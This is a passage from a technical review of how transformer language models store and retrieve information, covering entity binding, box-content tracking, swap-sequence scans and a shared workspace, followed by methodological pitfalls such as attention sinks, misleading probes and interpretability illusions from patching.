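To separate the mechanisms, the researchers chose two texts for which each one predicts a different answer. The original was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then inserted the final position's vector from the second run into the first:

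| What the inserted vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The second group in the list | jam |
| The name Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

In tests of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups of three items each, a group's place in the list almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For middle groups, place accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The name mattered most when the answer was the last item of its group, and the direct pointer mattered most when the answer was the first.

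The model could also have answered "pie" because the inserted vector already contained the word. To check this, the researchers used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. The vector did not make the model say "cod" when inserted at the layer just before retrieval, as expected if it was a pointer, since the original text had no "cod" to point to. It did make the model say "cod" one layer later.

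Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the group $i_P$ that the positional signal selects, and the curve is widest in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds weight to exactly one group. This formula scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's output probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula that always chose group $i_P$ scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by spreading probability evenly over all groups.

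The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It is a weaker kind of memory than a register file, in which every address works equally well. With about 10,000 tokens of filler text, Gemma had almost no positional information about the first half of the list apart from the first group, and the name had less influence too. The researchers suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

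Some of these signals also appear in the queries and keys that attention heads use to compute their scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers separate features for order and for names from them.

### When the contents change

The texts above state facts that never change, so they can't show how a model updates its memory. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts about seven boxes whose contents change through instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue.

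They first trained probes on the final position of CodeLlama-13B. Probes that predicted the location of every object were less than 30% accurate on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the requested box were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore doesn't carry a complete list of boxes to the end of the text. The memory could still be spread over earlier positions, but the researchers couldn't decode updated contents at the positions of the instructions either.

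Tang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model applies the instructions one after another in successive layers. If it did, a box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. This did not happen, so they concluded that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it knows which box the question is about.

Path patching identified the heads involved. When an instruction puts an object in a box, early heads link the object to the box, middle heads pass the object's order in the text to the final position, and late heads retrieve the object. For the initial description of the boxes, largely different heads perform the first step.

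The language models handle removal differently, by attaching a tag to the jar that suppresses the word everywhere. A register memory would delete the jar from Box 2 and leave other boxes alone. Such a tag should cause errors when, for example, an object leaves one box and later appears in another. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from the mechanism, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

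After two boxes swap contents, working out what one holds requires information about the other. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), Oh and Demberg used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in R and S. The correct answer to a question about R is then "sock". The model could update both boxes when it reads the instruction, or it could leave the original facts in place and look up S when asked about R.

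Their interventions support the second account. The word "sock" travels to the answer directly from its original mention, not through an updated Box R. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy when the model chose among the objects in the text. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads averaged 34%.

Oh and Demberg also replaced the attention weights of selected heads during the model's run on the original text, where the answer was in the second box mentioned. The new weights came from a text in which the answer was in the first box. With one group of heads, this raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in the original first box, by 6.79. Logits are the scores a model turns into probabilities, so this rise is large, but it does not show how often the answer changed. In a control, the other text had different objects but kept the answer in the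 same place as in the original, and the same heads raised the logit of the other text's object by only 0.26. These heads thus select the position to read from, while the content comes from the original text.

The circuit varies between models. The binding information appears in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in keys in Llama models. A head can also have more than one role. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a list of entity-tracking heads in LLaMA-7B, based on earlier work by Prakash and others. Head 23 in layer 11 appears in three of the list's groups, as a structure reader, a position detector and a position transmitter.

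### Four swaps, two mechanisms

A register that the model rewrites after each instruction is only one way to keep track of changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied another on sequences of rearrangements. Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC, and the model reads four swaps:

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BAC |
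| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCA |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | CBA |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | CAB |

A stepwise mechanism computes the last column from top to bottom, one row per layer. A scan combines the swaps themselves. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and so do swaps 3 and 4. A transformer can compute both combinations in the same layer because neither depends on the current order of the objects. The next layer combines them to get CAB. The number of swaps that one vector summarises can double with each layer, so 100 swaps need seven layers instead of 99.

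The two mechanisms respond differently to patching. Suppose that the model reads a sequence with a different first swap, and an experimenter restores the correct vectors at the first few positions after a chosen layer. The number of positions that the experimenter has to restore to get CAB back is:

| Layers completed | Stepwise | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

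A probe alone might not distinguish a stepwise mechanism from a scan at this length, because after two layers both have the order CBA at the third position. If an experimenter replaced that order with ABC, a stepwise model would apply the fourth swap and output ACB. A scan would still output CAB, because the fourth position never uses the third position's result.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and trained others from scratch. The models had to give the objects' order after every rearrangement. In patching experiments, the part of the sequence that mattered grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the models compute a scan. The number of orders that probes could read also grew exponentially with depth. In later layers, attention formed a sparse, tree-like pattern.

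Some models combined the scan with a shortcut based on parity. Every swap turns an even order into an odd one or the reverse. After four swaps the order must be even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB out of six possibilities. Certain heads in the early layers of these models attend to the odd rearrangements, and counting these is enough to find the parity. The scan then chooses among the remaining orders. On sequences longer than those in training, these models kept getting the parity right after they began to get the order wrong. Models that used only the scan generally generalized better to longer inputs.

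GPT-2 models split about evenly between the plain scan and the parity version. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which mechanism a model learned. Training on parity first reliably led to the parity version.

A model that uses a scan must show these patching and probing patterns, but Li and colleagues caution that showing them does not prove that a model uses one. The default model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers, so it could not have processed 100 rearrangements at one per layer. The absence of stepwise updating is therefore informative mainly for the first dozen or so rearrangements. A scan still moves information between positions and stores it for later use, but it stores a summary of changes, and no position needs to hold a register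 that the model rewrites at each step.

Tang and colleagues found no such build-up across layers in their box task. They suspect that the wording explains the difference, because "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the object, whereas "exchange places 1 and 2" affects whichever objects are there. Giving pretrained models long sequences of swaps in ordinary language, without fine-tuning, would help test this explanation.

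### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied storage, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over 1,000 texts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors.

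Much of the model's later computation draws on this small part. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing the ten most active directions at each position over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on these questions to almost zero, but hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

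Most of this evidence concerns the residual stream, not attention heads. When Gurnee and colleagues describe circuits that read from and write to the workspace, they mean projecting from the stream and adding to it. In one experiment on heads, the researchers used the value and output matrices to find the heads that copy workspace directions most strongly and faithfully, then ablated the top 1% in the relevant layers. The model's success rate at reporting a concept the researchers had inserted fell from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. These heads evidently carry workspace content between positions. But the researchers ignored queries and keys when selecting the heads, so the result doesn't show how the heads find a particular item.

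The workspace may also lack the links that a memory of facts requires. It could contain "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" without recording who lives where. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether workspace directions tie concepts to their roles and found no causal effect on this binding, although its positive controls worked. In two of three models, the same directions influenced answers about roles, so they can affect an answer even if the model doesn't use them to assign the roles.

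### How far these models are from the largest ones

Path patching requires access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their largest models, so outside researchers work with open models. The circuits of individual heads described here come from models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in the binding studies is Llama-3.1-405B. The workspace study used commercial Claude models whose sizes Anthropic does not publish, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

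Besides being larger, the strongest current models can write out many intermediate steps or keep notes, so they can store information in text. The models in the binding and box experiments had to answer at once. In the workspace study, removing active directions reduced Claude's performance on mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A current model could likewise track boxes by writing down their contents after every instruction, and experiments on immediate answers would not detect this.

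## How read and write patterns can mislead

Attention maps, probes and interventions can all make a model appear to use a memory it lacks, or hide a memory it has. The simplest mistake is to treat an attention weight as a measure of how much information moves.

### High weights on short vectors

The weight is only one of two factors in a head's result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote what a head adds at position $i$ as

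$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of position $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. The contribution of position $j$ has length $a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, so a high weight on a short vector may add very little.

Suppose a head at "y?" gives 0.9 of its attention to a start token and 0.1 to "y=2", and the transformed vectors of these tokens have lengths 1 and 10, respectively. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 and 1.0. On the attention map "y=2" seems negligible, yet it adds slightly more to the result than the start token does.

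Real models come close to these numbers. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured value vectors in several language models and found that the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in BERT, where many heads give high weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for this token, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator therefore contributed little, which explains why an earlier study found that changing its weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. In a German-to-English translation model, multiplying the weights by the vector lengths also matched source words to their translations more accurately than using the weights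 alone. Burtsev and colleagues used only attention weights to interpret the memory tokens in their own German-to-English model.

Attention sinks, the positions that absorb attention when a head has nothing to retrieve, are the main case of high weights on short vectors. They also arise on small algorithmic tasks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) trained a one-layer transformer in which a head is needed only to copy an earlier token when it meets a trigger. Without a trigger, the head attended to the start token. The model had nearly solved the task after 1,000 steps, but the start token's weight kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking. For a similar task, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help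 language models by preventing the layers from blending the positions too much.

Not every sink is idle, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, meaning that they send the same information to many positions. Both appear on the map as a vertical stripe. If a sink $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

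$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the sink, the other value vectors have length at most 10, and the head's output is zero, then the sink's value vector has length at most 1.11. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of normal length, and its head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

Fesser and colleagues found both idle and broadcasting sinks in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. Setting an idle sink's value to zero made little difference, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the model's final vectors. They also examined a model with registers, which are extra learned tokens much like memory tokens. The registers received most of the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most of these register sinks had short values, and a smaller group were broadcasting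 sinks.

A memory token that attracts a lot of attention could therefore also be broadcasting. A broadcast carries stored information, but it isn't a lookup, because every reader receives the same content regardless of its query.

The length of a contribution is a better guide to its importance than its attention weight, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers may respond strongly to a short vector in a particular direction. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that sink values point in unusual directions. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses the length of a head's whole output to find idle heads, for example those below 10% of their layer's average. Ablating these heads can then show whether the model depends on them.

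### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often fail to explain a model's predictions. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying text, then shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. They reasoned that if very different weights give the same answer, one can't say that the model gave its answer because it attended to particular words.

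Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model's attention weights can't take arbitrary values, because the model computes them from the same vectors that it averages. Weights that an experimenter sets by hand for one input may therefore be weights that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. In their view, a fair test has to train a complete model to reach the same predictions with different attention. They recommended training a model with even attention as well. If this model does just as well, the task doesn't need selective attention, and attention weights on that task are a poor test of whether attention explains a model's predictions.

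On algorithmic tasks, researchers can work out in advance which positions matter. In the example with "x=7", "y=2" and "z=5", moving the weight of 0.95 from "y=2" to "x=7" should change the answer from 2 to 7. If it doesn't, the head isn't supplying the answer. The sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues counted symbols, so attention spread evenly across positions was close to the solution. Insensitivity to the exact weights is therefore expected when a network counts symbols, but it is evidence against the claim that a head looks up a value.

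A recurrent network mixes information between positions as it reads the text, before attention uses it. A transformer does the same in its first attention layer, before later layers use the result. In the second layer, a token's position may hold a copy of the neighbouring token, so two different attention patterns can fetch the same information. The effect of shuffling attention weights is therefore easiest to interpret in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token.

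### Induction-like attention in random layers

A readable pattern may not be evidence that training shaped the attention layers. To test this, Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP weights of two-layer transformers at random values. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, and the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions.

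| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value stored under a marker | 100.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Recognising balanced brackets | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The second task is to look up a value by its marker among up to 30 pairs. Given "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the model has to answer 2. Although neither layer had been trained, a head in the first layer attended from each value to its marker, and a head in the second attended from the final "b" to the 2, which is the arrangement of an induction head.

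The random layers work because a wide network contains many possible computations, and training the input vectors selects directions in which one of them solves the task. A network of width 16 contains far fewer. Zhong and Andreas found that the models' internal vectors varied mainly within a small number of dimensions. Models with random layers are also much worse at memorising arbitrary pairs. In one test at width 128, a model with random layers learned 4.5% of the associations, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%.

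Information about which value followed the first "b" can reach the last position only through attention, and the trained input vectors determine where the heads attend. The attention pattern could therefore well be how the model solves the task, although Zhong and Andreas didn't intervene on it. But the experiment shows that a readable attention map doesn't imply that the attention weights learned an algorithm. Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting a model's parameter matrices, without its behaviour on natural data, may be a fundamentally limited way to understand what it learned.

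### Many attention patterns for one function

Balanced brackets are a good test of memory because the usual algorithm uses a stack. The algorithm puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. When it reaches a closing bracket, it checks that the top bracket matches and removes it from the stack. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed next is "]". A transformer that imitated the algorithm directly would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier studies had reported this pattern.

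Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with completely even attention. The essential requirement is that a matched pair has no net effect:

$$u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $u$ is what each bracket contributes to the second attention layer's result. To see why this is enough, suppose, as a simplification, that each opening bracket adds 1 to a slot for its type and depth, and its partner subtracts 1 from the same slot. After "[()", the slot for round brackets at depth 2 is back to zero, while the slot for square brackets at depth 1 still holds 1. Averaging evenly over the brackets leaves the first slot at zero and the second above zero, so the MLP can use the current depth to select the right slot and predict "]". The model has all the information in the stack, but its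 attention map shows no selective read because the selection happens in the MLP.

Trained models used a wide range of attention patterns, most of which didn't resemble a stack. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models on sequences with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four, and each model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. They compared the second-layer attention maps of 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights, using the sum of squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

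Part of this variety may come from models that had learned only an approximation. The models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, but those that came closer to cancelling matched pairs did better. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on long sequences. The variety also depended on how much freedom the model had. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24.

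Wen and colleagues criticize only methods that examine one component in isolation, and they don't claim that readable patterns never occur. Attention maps can still be a useful source of hypotheses. In *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025) trained a transformer on the zeta map, which pairs up certain strings of 0s and 1s. The model had one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head per attention block. It reached 100% accuracy, and its attention appeared to skip the 1s in the input. Blocking all attention to the 1s lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. The researchers derived a new algorithm from the attention maps and proved that it computes the zeta map.

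The proof shows that the algorithm is correct, but not that the model runs it. Huang and colleagues also report a "surprising diversity of solutions", so another model with perfect accuracy may work differently.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Part of the evidence about the zeta model came from a probe that recovered the "level" at each position from the encoder's vectors. The level is the number of ones so far minus the number of zeros, and the algorithm needs it at every position. Huang and colleagues took this result as confirmation that the model computes the levels. But the levels follow directly from the input, and no experiment tested whether changing a level would change the output.

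A probe can also do the computation it seems to detect. One of Zhong and Andreas's comparisons shows this, though they didn't design it to study probes. They trained only the output matrix and left the rest of the network random, including the input vectors, so the matrix was a linear probe on an untrained model. For addition modulo 199, it was right on 47.9% of the training pairs but only 0.4% of new pairs, which is about chance, so it had memorised answers.

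Testing on new data doesn't always prevent a misleading result. The same procedure recognised balanced brackets with 92.3% accuracy on test strings, although nothing inside the network had learned about brackets. A probe with that accuracy on a trained model would therefore be weak evidence that training had produced a stack.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks as a remedy. The experimenter assigns each word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. In the register task, one could assign a random digit to every combination of register and symbol. If a probe predicts these digits almost as well as it predicts the contents of Reg0, its success with Reg0 is weak evidence about the model.

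Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Patches that open a dormant route

Interventions test use directly, but a patch that replaces only part of a vector can create the effect it is supposed to detect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs its own input. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and then the output

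$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although it could affect the output.

Suppose that the input is 1, so the three numbers are $(1, 0, 1)$, and an experimenter patches in values from a run on 5. Replacing the third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output 5, as expected. But the experimenter could also patch along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and this patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two numbers, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is again $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, although neither of these two numbers carries the input to the output in normal operation.

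Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that the model uses the order in which the two names first appear, and that one MLP layer contributes almost nothing. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction that has the desired effect on the output when replaced. The first column of results gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that a patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

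| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

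The disconnected part of the MLP direction can't influence the output by itself, yet removing it eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this error.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about the geometry of representations. They applied the same test to the third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and found that its direction also has a part that can't influence the output. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer would fail the test. They also consider 4.2% changed answers a failure to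 find anything, given that the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right.

The objection to the test is sound, at least in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's division into three numbers is arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer can swap the roles of the good and the misleading direction. Checking for unusual internal states doesn't distinguish the two directions either. The first and third numbers are always equal, so no input produces $(3, 2, 1)$ or $(1, 0, 5)$.

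In GPT-2, however, the MLP layer is a distinct component, and replacing the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. On the metric, Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Researchers still disagree about whether a direction in this layer can count as part of the mechanism when the layer as a whole has no such effect.

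### Parts with larger effects than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this comparison with the whole into a general test. They proved that when a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole vector. The tiny network allows an exact check. Patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by +4 along the misleading direction, by +4 for the third number, and by −4 along the remaining direction, which is the difference between the first two numbers. These add up to +4, the effect of replacing all three numbers.

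Replacing a part can shift the output more than replacing the whole only if the rest pulls the output back, so a part with a larger effect doesn't necessarily represent the variable more cleanly. Search methods that reward larger effects tend to find parts that the rest counteracts. On a movie-review task in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned by DAS shifted the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. In fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect of replacing the entire input.

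By this standard, even the successful GPT-2 result is somewhat inflated. The learned direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, while the whole stream removed 123.6%. The direction may still be the right one, but its higher score isn't evidence that it is better than the whole stream.

Several of the memory experiments avoid this problem. Soni and colleagues replaced complete keys and queries in the reference-back model without searching for an effective direction. The study of assignment programs used classifiers to choose the components for names and numbers by what they could predict, not by how strongly swapping them changed the answer. A dormant route is still possible there, but the selection method didn't favour one.

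### Clean-up and backup

Replacing a whole vector can have little effect even when earlier layers wrote to it, because later layers sometimes cancel what those layers wrote. In gelu-4l, a four-layer language model, a head in the first layer adds a vector to the residual stream, where it stays through the second layer. Six heads in the third layer then cancel about 90% of it by adding approximately its negative. Subtracting the first-layer head's output from the six heads' value inputs stops most of the cancellation, so the six heads are responding to that vector.

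Later heads can remove what an earlier head wrote, which is the closest thing to an erase operation in a transformer. A probe on the final layer would then find no trace of the removed information, even though the second layer may have used it. Researchers can also make the opposite error and overestimate a head's role when they multiply its output directly by the model's output matrix to estimate which words it favours. In gelu-4l, this method makes the first head appear important for predicting certain words, but the head's score hardly changes when it receives unrelated text, and later heads remove most of its output.

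Other components can also compensate for an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup components, which do little in a normal run but take over when an earlier component is missing. Suppose that one head fetches the value of y and another does so only if the first fails. Removing the first leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher could conclude that it did nothing. Measuring the second head's output before and after the removal would show the change, and removing both heads would show that the model needs at least one of them.

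### More than one explanation for a network

Even if every intervention gives the predicted result, another description may fit equally well. Researchers use maps to connect a network's vectors with the variables of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network fits any algorithm if these maps can be arbitrarily complex. A powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. For example, it could take a vector that contains only the original assignments, look up y, and label the result "register y".

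The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. More flexible maps increase this risk, but simpler ones can miss variables that the model represents in a complicated way. The paper recommends using flexible maps where simple ones fail, then checking whether the apparent pathway is parasitic.

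*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even in small networks, several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and one algorithm can match different parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a model and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without showing where the model represents each variable. In addition to this agreement, it therefore requires an explicit assignment of separate parts of the network to the algorithm's variables.

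Interventions are better at eliminating explanations than at proving that only one remains. In the reference-back model, for example, the patches ruled out a model that doesn't use register names, but they couldn't distinguish a selective write from filtering at the read. An experiment is therefore most useful when it separates two explanations that someone might hold.

### Tests that separate memory from its look-alikes

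The first comparison for an attention map is with even attention. This comparison changed the interpretation of the "writer" heads in the Sudoku model, and it needs an adjustment in models with a causal mask. With ten positions, an even head gives the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second and 1/10 at the last. Across all ten positions, the first token's weight averages 0.29 and the last token's averages 0.01. A map can therefore show strong attention to the start of the sequence even when the head weights all visible tokens equally.

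Applying the same labels to an untrained copy of the model reveals other artefacts. Makelov and colleagues cite a case from image recognition in which a popular method for highlighting important pixels gave similar results on trained and untrained networks. Zhong and Andreas's results suggest two versions of this check for transformers, one in which all the weights are random and one in which only the input and output vectors are trained. A pattern that appears only in the second version depends on training but does not require trained attention layers.

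Researchers should write down the answer they expect before an intervention. A specific prediction, such as "the answer will change from 2 to 9 for y and stay 7 for x", is unlikely to come true by accident. "The answer will change" is a weaker prediction because damage to the model can also change an answer. Liang and colleagues made a specific prediction about the marker for unused relations in their looped model. They added the marker to a used relation to make it available again, and subtracted it from an unused one, which prevented the model from selecting that relation properly.

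A control task that removes the need for memory can show whether a pattern depends on that need, as the reference-back variants with separate symbols did for register names. For the simple register task, the question could include the answer, as in "y? (2)". If a model trained on this version develops the same attention from "y?" to "y=2", the pattern isn't specific to models that must retrieve the value.

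One model may not be typical, so several training runs are necessary, and a handful is often too few. If a mechanism arises in 55% of runs, five runs will all show it about 5% of the time. For 20 runs to all show it that often, it would have to arise in about 86% of runs.

Researchers can test their methods on models whose mechanism they already know. For example, if a method reports a lookup in a transformer compiled by Tracr, they can check the result against the program. A good test set would include pairs of models that give the same answers by different means, such as sorting by lookup and sorting by counting, because a method that always reports a lookup would do well on a set containing only lookups. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024) addresses this by training transformers so that interventions on their components have the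 same effects as in a known circuit. These models have more realistic weights, but because training forces them to follow the circuit, a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the backup heads, partial shortcuts and duplicate copies found in models trained without that constraint.
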